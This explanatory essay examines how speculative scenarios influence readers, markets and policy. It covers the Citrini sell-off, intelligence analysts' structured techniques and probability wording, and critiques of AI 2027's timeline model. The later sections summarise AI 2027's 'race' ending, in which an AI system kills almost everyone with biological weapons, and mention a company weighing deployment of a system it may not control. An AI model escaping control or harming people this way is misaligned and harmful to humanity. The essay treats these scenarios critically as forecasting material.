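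The forum post *Consume fiction wisely* gives an example of how fiction can distort expectations. Aliens who came to exterminate us could throw a rock at the planet at a hundredth of the speed of light, but many people would expect a hard-fought war with heavy losses on both sides, as in *Independence Day*. A film about the rock would be over in minutes, so audiences have seen many wars with aliens and hardly any quick defeats. Similarly, people who learned about rogue AI from films may expect robots with guns and a resistance movement, and find a quiet takeover through computer networks less believable.

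Yudkowsky's argument that a film is no evidence that something will happen also implies that a scenario shouldn't be considered less likely just because it resembles a film. However, a close match with a familiar plot may suggest that the author chose the steps for drama, which is a reason to check them more carefully, but not to reject them unread.

Researchers don't know how often people dismiss scenarios for this reason. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about existential risk were unpopular, but their test could not show why. They mention several other explanations, including that people may not want to think about death or may find exponential growth hard to grasp. A direct test would show one group a scenario that echoes a film, show another group the same scenario without the echoes, and ask both how probable it is. None of the AI experiments described above did this.

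Audiences do not always dismiss dramatic stories. The 1983 television film *The Day After* showed the aftermath of a nuclear war, and Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that mobilised the public. They think it succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Audiences have no comparable images or memories of an AI disaster.

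### The Citrini sell-off

In February 2026, an AI scenario reached an audience with money at stake. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo to investors from June 2028. In the story, AI agents become good enough to replace office workers. The workers then spend less, so companies sell less and protect their profits by buying more AI and laying off more people. Meanwhile, AI shopping assistants look for the lowest price every time, which ruins delivery apps and lets customers avoid card fees. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak, and professionals are struggling to keep up their mortgages.

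The piece opens with the words "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction", and a note near the end reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and that some of these things will certainly not happen. But it also uses named companies, exact figures and invented news headlines, including a Bloomberg report that the software company ServiceNow had lost 18% of its value. Fortune (2026) described a risk that investors would come to treat the story as fact as they shared it by phone. Green and Brock's results with students suggest that a label has little effect even on readers who see it.

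The Dow Jones index lost 1.7% on Monday and the S&P 500 lost 1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. IBM fell 13%, according to Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most in 25 years*. DoorDash and American Express, which both suffer badly in the story, fell at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa fell at least 4%. One strategist said of the market, "Now a literal work of fiction sends it into a tailspin".

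Several other things happened at about the same time. On Monday the AI company Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, links IBM's fall to that announcement. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) reports that the writer Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies among software companies, and that investors were also trying to understand changes to American tariffs. ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, said a storm had left trading desks short of staff. It called the fall in the S&P 500 "an average bad day" and noted that shares recovered most of their losses on Tuesday.

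Investors were also already nervous. Technology shares had been falling in waves since Anthropic released a set of tools on 30 January, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026). An index of software companies had lost more than 30% since October, according to a Reuters report published on London South East.

The timing does not settle the question. The essay was public on Sunday, and prices fell in overnight trading. But on Monday the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before it dropped, as Sosnick observed that day in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (2026). A later paper, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), measured unusual share price movements around 24 February. Its main measure combines that day with the days before and after, so it cannot separate the essay's effect from the COBOL announcement or the recovery.

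The pattern of losses is the best evidence that the essay affected share prices. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) found the losses concentrated in the sectors that the scenario described, and a tool for modernising COBOL would not give investors a reason to sell shares in a food delivery company. The essay probably explains a good part of the falls at delivery and payment companies, much less of the fall at IBM, and an unknown part of the fall in the wider market. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) is similarly cautious, describing the dip as perhaps the first of its kind "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

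Even where the essay did move prices, investors need not have believed it. Suppose it raised their estimate of the chance of a crisis in which a delivery company loses 60% of its value from zero to 5%. The shares should then fall by about 5% × 60% = 3%, even though investors still think the crisis very unlikely. A 6% fall would require a 10% chance. Traders who thought the story absurd could also have sold because they expected others to sell. Share prices reflect both motives, so they are a poor measure of how plausible readers found the scenario.

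In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the stock market's reaction with the response to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. Later historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938, and the press may be just as tempted to exaggerate fiction's effect on the market.

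Some critics rejected the essay because of its genre, and others examined its argument. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called it "science fiction". The trading firm Citadel Securities answered with current economic data, including rising demand for software engineers, in a report covered by Fortune (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay excellent speculative fiction but denied that its spiral follows, because prices would fall along with wages and the government could limit the damage, according to a round-up by the CHRO Association. He also thought that AI as capable as the story assumes would probably lead to superintelligence, which would make the economic analysis irrelevant. Unlike Yared's remark, the other objections give readers something to weigh against the scenario step by step.

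### Scenarios in politics

Four months later, eight AI researchers, policy specialists and investors published *Europe 2031*, in which Europe fails to build its own AI industry and ends up at the mercy of the United States and China. It opens with a woman named Caroline splashing cold water on her face in a Washington bathroom, her hands shaking. She fails to persuade Europe to act in time, and her mother dies.

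Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, complains that speculative stories about AI now steer policy. Citing *The Guardian*, he notes that members of the European Parliament had read *Europe 2031* and that it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. US Vice President JD Vance has said he read *AI 2027*. Pearl told readers of his own book of hypothetical disasters not to base decisions on it, but some asked him for advice anyway.

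He objects mainly to the method, in which the author begins with a catastrophe and works backwards, keeping only the steps that lead there. Yudkowsky makes the same point about screenwriters, and it is a sound reason not to treat a finished story as evidence of how likely its ending is. But working backwards is also a sensible way to find out what would have to go wrong, and people who plan for accidents do it routinely. It misleads when the author hides the selection or the reader forgets it. Also, not every AI scenario is written this way.

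Pearl concedes that a speculative story can "clear away mental fog", particularly when people already talk about a danger without thinking about how it would come about. Citrini Research defended its essay similarly, saying it wanted to model a possibility few people had explored and leave readers better prepared. An investor who had never considered what AI shopping assistants might do to card fees could learn something from the essay, so this is a reasonable defence of writing it, but it does not justify acting on its 10.2% unemployment rate.

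It is unclear whether politicians make that distinction. The reports about *Europe 2031* show that some influential people read and discussed it, but not what they believed beforehand or whether Caroline contributed to any change of mind. An official who already wanted Europe to spend more on AI could find the story useful without being persuaded by it.

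## How do intelligence analysts structure speculation, and does it help?

Intelligence analysts often write for officials about things nobody can yet confirm, such as whether a government will fall or an army will invade. Unlike *Europe 2031*, their reports must follow rules for presenting such judgments. Many analysts also use structured analytic techniques, which are fixed procedures that make their assumptions and alternatives visible. The rules and techniques give readers more to check, but there is much less evidence that they make the judgments more accurate.

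American agencies tightened their rules after two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons that preceded the 2003 invasion. The National Intelligence University notes that the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons used confidence terms without explaining them. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a 2004 reform law passed by Congress made structured techniques compulsory, and other Western countries made similar changes.

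### What the American standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets the main rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate information from assumptions and judgments, assess plausible alternatives, and acknowledge significant evidence against their conclusions. When an argument depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong.

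An analyst reporting on the village bakery might write that the baker's accountant, who has seen the books, says sales have fallen by a quarter. The analyst would state separately that the report assumes the landlord will renew the lease, and that the bakery will probably close if he does not. A reader who knows the landlord can dispute the assumption without questioning the sales figures.

Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence reflects the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment. We can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But someone who gives the bakery a 50% chance of closing because they know nothing about it should have low confidence in that figure. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers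 might confuse them.

For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of words:

| First set | Second set | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

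The table has no term for probabilities below 1%, so an analyst cannot use it to distinguish a one-in-200 chance of disaster from a one-in-a-million chance.

### Assumptions and rival explanations

In a key assumptions check, analysts list what has to be true for their conclusion to hold. They ask why they believe each item, when it might fail, and what would then happen to the conclusion. A forecast that the bakery will survive might assume that the landlord renews the lease, the baker stays healthy and the council refuses the supermarket. A reader who knows about the baker's bad back can then question the second assumption. However, the list will leave out any assumption the analysts didn't notice they were making.

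Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite explanation and neglecting the others. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). His interest in the problem began with Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom some American officials took for a planted agent. Heuer concluded that these officials had not looked hard enough for other explanations of the suspicious facts.

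The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely. If a bakery's sales were falling, for example, the three hypotheses might be a new supermarket, roadworks that stop at weekends, and worse bread.

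| Evidence | Supermarket | Roadworks | Worse bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday sales have fallen by a quarter since March | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The butcher next door has lost no trade | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Saturday sales have not changed | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Regular customers say they now buy bread with their weekly shop | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−1** | **−3** | **−2** |

The supermarket comes out as the most likely explanation. The fall in weekday sales doesn't help anyone choose between the three hypotheses, because it fits them all equally well. Suppose the analyst initially gives the supermarket 50%, the roadworks 30% and the bread 20%, and thinks each would cause such a fall nine times out of ten. Multiplying each figure by 0.9 gives 45, 27 and 18, in the same proportions as before, so the probabilities stay at 50%, 30% and 20%.

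Evidence changes these probabilities only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose customers would mention their weekly shop 80% of the time if the supermarket is to blame and 20% of the time if it isn't. Hearing them mention it would then raise the probability that the supermarket is to blame from 50% to 80%.

Scenario writers can easily pile up evidence that does not favour one possibility over another. Rising spending on data centres, for example, fits both a story in which AI transforms the economy and one in which investors lose their money. Such evidence may still count against a possibility missing from the list. The fall in the bakery's sales, for instance, rules out the idea that nothing has changed.

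The scoring rule is harder to defend. It counts the customers' remarks against the roadworks but gives the supermarket no credit for them. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the rule may come from a misuse of the philosopher Karl Popper's work. Popper argued that observations can refute a universal claim but never prove it, since one black swan shows that not all swans are white. But intelligence questions are usually about particular events, and one contrary fact seldom settles them.

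Analysts are also supposed to test whether their conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. If the butcher sells mainly to restaurants, that row means little. Without it, the supermarket is still the most likely explanation, but the roadworks overtake the bread for second place. A reader can run the same test on a published matrix, but not on an analyst's unexplained opinion.

### Unlikely events and alternative futures

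Analysts use other techniques to explore what might happen next. The CIA's official handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer*, presents structured techniques as a way to deal with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind.

In a "what if" analysis, the analyst assumes that an event has already happened and explains how it came about. In a high-impact/low-probability analysis, the analyst picks an event that most colleagues consider unlikely and describes how it could happen and how much damage it would do. An analyst might use this second format for an oven fire that destroys the bakery and the flats above it.

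Both techniques work backwards from an outcome, the method Pearl criticises in AI scenarios. But here the author tells readers that the outcome was the starting point, so they know the event is in the paper because it matters, not because it is likely. That warning may not be enough, because Tetlock's experts raised their estimates after imagining detailed versions of an event, although nobody had told them it was likely. An author can reduce the risk of readers doing the same by stating the event's probability next to the story.

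Indicators are observable events that analysts list in advance as signs that a particular future is approaching. The directive calls for them wherever they could change a judgment. Like good evidence in a matrix, a good indicator is much more likely to appear if that future is coming than if it is not. The supermarket chain buying land on the bypass is a good indicator that a shop is coming, while villagers discussing the supermarket is a weak one because they would probably do that either way. Good indicators let readers check a scenario as events unfold and make it harder for the author to claim later that the scenario had included whatever happened.

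In a common form of alternative futures analysis, a group picks two important and uncertain forces and combines their extremes into four futures. For the village, the forces might be whether the supermarket opens and whether the rent rises. A reader can check whether each future follows from its assumptions, but the method does not show which future is most likely.

*Global Trends 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council published in 2021, is a larger exercise of this kind. It describes trends in population, the environment, economics and technology, then presents five scenarios. In one, democracies led by the United States recover; in another, the international system drifts without clear leadership; and in a third, the United States and China compete while trading with each other. The other two involve more radical change, with the world splitting into self-sufficient blocs in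 one and a food crisis leading to a global coalition on the environment in the other.

The council built the scenarios around three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors deal with one another, and what governments prioritize. Readers can trace the differences between the futures to different answers. However, the scenarios have no probabilities, so an official who has to choose between preparing for rival blocs and for a food crisis needs an estimate from somewhere else.

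### Tests of competing hypotheses

Psychologists have tested analysis of competing hypotheses more than the other techniques. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half the analysts to receive half a day's training in the method and then use it on a puzzle. The others worked however they liked.

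In the puzzle, a captured man belonged to one of four invented tribes. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts learned twelve facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, then by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, he is most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46%.

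Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave after solving the puzzle. The table combines results from both papers:

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well the evidence discriminated | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% (of the 16 who could be assessed) |
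| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average total probability for the four tribes | 177% | 154% |

Trained analysts were much better at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the facts' real value, compared with 0.17 in the untrained group. But they were hardly more likely to find the right answer. Someone guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

One likely reason is that the method has no step for base rates, which here are the sizes of the tribes. Someone who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would give the Acanda 36% and the Conda 33%, and choose the wrong tribe. The bakery matrix also leaves out base rates, such as how often supermarkets, roadworks and bad bread have hurt other village bakeries.

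The trained group's totals for the four tribes were further above 100% than the other group's, although the difference could be due to chance. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, both groups' totals were close to 100%, as support theory predicts for two outcomes.

The indicators were also weak. Eighteen of the trained analysts listed 68 in all. Of these, 22 could support their conclusion, 19 could count against it, and 27 could do either, depending on circumstances. A long list of indicators therefore doesn't prove that an author has risked being wrong.

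Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only evidence against each hypothesis, so this experiment tested the method as people use it. Better training might produce better results. The experiment could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy because the groups were so small. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that failed on a simple puzzle should succeed on messier, real intelligence. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the puzzle supplied all four hypotheses and so could not test whether the method helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed.

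Other experiments give the method little more support. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 study of 24 people in which the method reduced bias towards an initial hypothesis only among those without experience of analysis. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either an explanation of the method or general information about bias. The students then read about a suspect and chose which further evidence to collect. Both groups mostly chose questions that could help clear the suspect, and they rated the likelihood of guilt similarly. Only about a third of the students who had learned the method reported using its matrix.

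Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued more broadly in 2018 that structured techniques treat each bias as if analysts could only err in one direction. An analyst who hears many warnings about overconfidence may become underconfident, and an earlier study had found that intelligence forecasts were already underconfident. In the terms used earlier, such warnings may move a threshold without improving discrimination.

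Their other objection was that the techniques do not account for inconsistency and may increase it. An analyst filling in a matrix has to decide whether "consistent" means that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, or only that the two seem to go together. The British experiment supports this objection, since only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence.

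Heuer doubted that the method needed such tests. In 2010 he wrote that common sense was enough to show that analysis would improve if analysts started with several hypotheses and looked for evidence against them. But in the British experiment, training improved people's judgment of evidence without leading to better conclusions, so a method that sounds sensible may still not improve analysis.

Statistical corrections did more for accuracy in the same experiment. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error by about a third. Averaging the adjusted estimates across analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. These corrections would not show a reader why any of the analysts favoured a particular tribe.

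Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that agencies should combine forecasting methods with structured techniques. That would address one weakness of the matrix, which leaves out the base rates that forecasters usually start from.

### How readers interpret "likely"

In the 1950s, the CIA's Sherman Kent discovered how little analysts agreed on what probability words meant. A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main report series in 1976. But nearly four decades later, the directive still required words.

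The official table helps only if readers see it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed eight sentences from American intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. One group saw the probability words without numbers. Other groups could open the official table through a link, see the numerical range by moving the mouse over the word, or read it in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone then gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the reports' authors meant.

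The researchers measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range was 5–20%, the two shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they spanned, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% for words with numbers in brackets. The link and the mouse-over made little difference. In an earlier study of climate reports, people opened a similar link only about one time in eight.

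This measure penalizes precise readers. Someone who takes "likely (55–80%)" to mean 60–70% has understood the estimate but scores only 40%. People who saw the brackets could also have copied the numbers unthinkingly. But the basic result does not depend on one measure. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people and found that numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone on three measures. Numbers also helped people distinguish low probabilities from high ones.

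People with professional training still interpret expressions of probability differently. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets to estimate probabilities from words or from the thickness or darkness of lines on a chart. Participants were more sensitive to differences in probability when they read words than when they judged thickness, but not more than when they judged darkness. Their answers varied widely in all three formats, and their estimates for the words did not fully match the official meanings.

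Readers who want to combine probabilities need exact figures. Mandel, Tran and colleagues, in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, found that people calculated more accurately with exact probabilities than with words, but that ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" were no better than words. This matters for scenarios with many steps. Suppose an author calls each of eight steps "likely", given the steps before it. The official scale defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, so the whole story has a probability between 0.55⁸ and 0.8⁸, or about 1% to 17%, which is "very unlikely" at best on the same scale.

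Numbers can also affect how much readers trust a forecaster, whether or not the forecaster deserves it. Two experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that forecasters who gave a low probability to an event that then happened kept more credibility if they had used numbers. If the event did not happen, words were better for their credibility. Words also conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. An author who wants readers to judge the risk for themselves therefore has good reason to give a number.

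### Does transparency help the reader?

Practitioners reply that critics put too much weight on accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, calls structured techniques "thinking tools" and argues that their main value is to make reasoning clearer and easier to defend. Commanders can judge how much to rely on an assessment if they can see its assumptions, indicators and rejected alternatives. Without these, they have no way to tell whether an expert's opinion is sound, even if it makes a good story.

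Gustafson also suggests that structured analysis may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 while their French and German counterparts did not. One success is weak evidence for a method, especially since the countries may have had different information. The argument that structured analysis helps analysts learn is stronger. If analysts record their reasoning, colleagues can later work out which assumption failed, and that feedback can improve future forecasts even if the technique did not improve the original one.

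But a written record helps only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 trained analysts gave final answers that did not match their own revised matrices. Someone reading only the matrix would have misunderstood what those analysts concluded. A careful reader with both the matrix and the final answer could have noticed the mismatch and asked about it.

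The experiments on competing hypotheses described above measured how the method affected the people using it, not whether readers make good use of such records. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) noted in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation of any kind. The best evidence about readers is on probability words. It shows that numbers help people understand what an author means, but it doesn't show that they help people notice when the author is wrong.

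Showing the reasoning may not be enough. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, arguments narrowed the gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers. Anyone can fill a matrix with weak evidence and generous ratings, so a matrix could have a similar effect if readers take a neat table as a sign of careful work.

A direct test would give readers well-grounded and poorly grounded assessments, each written both as ordinary prose and in a structured form that sets out its assumptions, alternatives and indicators. It would show whether the structure helps readers tell good assessments from bad ones or only makes them more willing to accept any assessment.

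## How are AI scenarios built, and what can a reader check?

People who write about the future of AI use four main formats: a single detailed story, a set of contrasting futures, a tree of questions about future events, and a rating of the evidence for each part of an argument. Readers can check different things in each format. For example, a detailed story can give specific dates for its predictions, but it does not show which steps its writers doubt.

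### How the authors wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of this kind. A fictional American company called OpenBrain, racing a Chinese rival, builds a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, which take over more and more of the work of AI research. In the "race" ending, an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, while a "slowdown" ending turns out better.

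Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started over. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. If so, Pearl's complaint about authors who start from a catastrophe and work backwards does not apply to the race ending. It fits the slowdown ending better, because the team added that branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The two endings are therefore not necessarily equally likely.

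The team also collected comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments or companies and pursue their own side's interests. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. It therefore mixes forecasting with storytelling, and readers cannot always tell which details the authors would defend.

Many details in *AI 2027* are specific enough to check. *AI 2027* puts the computing used to train Agent-1 at 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as much as for OpenAI's GPT-4, and assumes that rival companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives its author's views and not those of the whole institute, disputes the assumption about rivals. The author expects the leading companies to stay close together because researchers change employers and talk at parties.

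### Why the likeliest path runs too fast

The title AI 2027 could easily make readers think that its authors expected all this by 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely when they published the scenario, but that their median dates were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening.

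Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. Public forecasts of human-level AI had a similar shape when the story came out. According to MIRI, forecasts on the sites Metaculus and Manifold peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031.

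Events in a story move even faster when the writer always chooses the most likely next step. Suppose the village baker refits the shop in ten steps, and each step has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of hitting trouble and taking four. If the writer always chooses the more likely outcome, the shop reopens after ten months. But the chance of no trouble in any of the ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the median time is 22 months.

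Stories about AI have the same problem. A war over Taiwan, new tariffs on chips or a strict law may each be unlikely at any given moment, so a story made of likely steps leaves them all out, yet some event like these will probably happen. A surprise could also speed up progress, but the MIRI author thinks surprises can delay it by much more than they can speed it up. The author largely shares the AI 2027 team's fears, and predicts that people will later mock the story for being too fast even if the team's actual forecasts were reasonable.

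Stating the median next to the story is a simpler remedy than adding an invented war, which would not solve the problem. The war would make the story better reflect how untidy history is, but it would also add one more specific event that probably won't happen.

### The dispute over the timeline model

In the story, AI systems become superhuman programmers in early 2027, and a supplement presents two models of when this might happen. The simpler one uses tests by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long they would take a person. In early 2025, AI systems could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, thought a superhuman programmer would have to manage tasks that take a person ten years. Another forecaster put the threshold at tasks that take a month and a half.

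Each forecaster gave about 40% to steady growth, with the task length doubling every 4.5 months, and about 40% to accelerating growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The choice makes a large difference:

| Task length required | Doublings needed | Time with steady growth | Time with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
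| Ten years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Unlimited | Infinitely many | Never | 45 months |

These figures assume a 2,000-hour working year and leave out a further speed-up that the model adds because AI helps with research. Under accelerating growth, raising the required task length eightyfold adds only about eight months. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whether the AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or one second. The forecasters stopped using the curve once it reached the required level, so they did not predict unlimited task lengths. But the date depends largely on the curve's shape, so the choice of shape needs good evidence.

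A computational physicist who reviewed the code in 2025 found little evidence for it. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached tasks of infinite length, while the other reached tasks only a few months long.

He also found that a graph the forecasters had shared to illustrate their forecast did not come from the model. Lifland compared it with simulation runs and agreed that it was not representative. The forecasters had entered their own estimates for an important date in their preferred model, although the date seemed to come from a curve fitted to test scores. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those estimates.

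Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some points and disputed others, agreed to delete one argument for accelerating growth, and released a revised model. The AI 2027 website now links to newer forecasts from January 2026.

Progress could still be fast. GO-Science cites growth in task length from 2024 to 2026 that amounts to a doubling about every three months, although those estimates count tasks that AI completes half the time and are not directly comparable with the model's figures. Two years of fast growth fit many different curves, and a badly supported model can still give roughly the right date.

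A critic found the weaknesses and the authors corrected some of them, which could not have happened if they had published only the story and not the code. However, finding the weaknesses took the right training and a great deal of spare time. Most readers saw a persuasive graph and had no way of knowing that it did not come from the model.

### One vivid path and its missing steps

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the story gives readers one vivid path without probabilities for its steps or a serious analysis of alternatives. This reminds him of the Linda problem, in which people judge a more detailed description to be more likely, even though added detail can only lower its probability. He also thinks the storytelling covers gaps in the argument. For example, where a reader might ask how OpenBrain built Agent-3, the story moves on to the president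 and his advisers, who have seen Agent-3 in a briefing.

To show how improbable the story is, Marcus imagines eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The chance that all eight happen is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. This result depends heavily on the 5% figure. If each development had a 50% chance, the chance of all eight would be about 0.4%, a hundred million times higher.

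The developments are not independent either, since an AI system that is good at AI research makes the next improvement more likely. Marcus himself says that if one step is late, the later steps will be too. His calculation therefore applies to this story on this schedule, and is little evidence of whether people will lose control of AI later or in some other way.

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, accepts part of this criticism in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It admits that a story does not show which parts its writers are confident about or which details matter to the conclusion. It also warns that describing a future in painstaking detail can make that future seem more likely. It recommends more scenarios with different starting points, along with supplements and footnotes, though footnotes help only people who read them.

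Other critics focus on the ending. In *My response to AI 2027* (vitalik.eth, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that only one side in the story gets extraordinary powers from AI. If human defenders also have advanced technology, a plan to kill nearly everyone with biological weapons is far less certain to succeed. Readers without expert knowledge can test any scenario this way, by asking whether everyone in it can use the invented technology.

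In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and then cover the extinction itself in "two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that a worldwide attack would be extremely hard to organise in secret. Kaveh thinks shortages and delays limit even a very intelligent opponent in the physical world, so we can't predict that it would win in the way we can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without knowing their moves.

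This is a fair criticism of a story that names a year and a weapon, because readers can compare its schedule with how long factories take to build. The criticism supports "not by 2030" much better than "probably never", since a delay gives both people and an AI system more time. People could also lose control of AI without the attack in the story.

### Using scenarios to test policies

The AI Futures Project also uses scenarios to test policies. It asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests.

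Some proposals turn out to be incomplete. Someone who wants America to beat China to human-level AI may not know what America should do after winning. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause might prevent some risky products, but it would not help much at the crisis point in AI 2027, when OpenBrain has to choose between using a system it may not be able to control and letting a rival two months behind catch up.

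The exercise also changed the group's own plans. While writing a new scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development, then realised that the two countries had too little technology to verify each other's compliance. It added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story. The group compares this kind of test to requiring a blueprint from anyone who bids for a building contract. A builder who cannot produce one should not get the contract, although having one doesn't prove that the building will be good.

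One reader objected that governments often act on impulse rather than in their own interests. The group allows for this but wants the author to explain why an actor would behave that way.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a complete plan as a scenario. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies make all their AI research public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* recommends the agreement but does not predict that it will happen. It does predict what would follow from the agreement, but readers can check those predictions against events only if the countries make one like it.

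The website helps readers see which parts the authors are less sure about. One supplement covers the plan's assumptions, another compares the plan with alternatives, and the site lists topics such as space governance under "speculative analysis".

The newsletter Faster, Please! suggests that readers can reasonably dismiss a whole scenario if one of its key premises is plainly absurd, and it roughly takes this view of AI 2040. An absurd premise is a good reason not to expect the future in the story, but it does not show whether the proposed agreement would work. In Nordmann's terms, a claim can be plausible inside an assumed world even if that world is not a plausible successor to ours.

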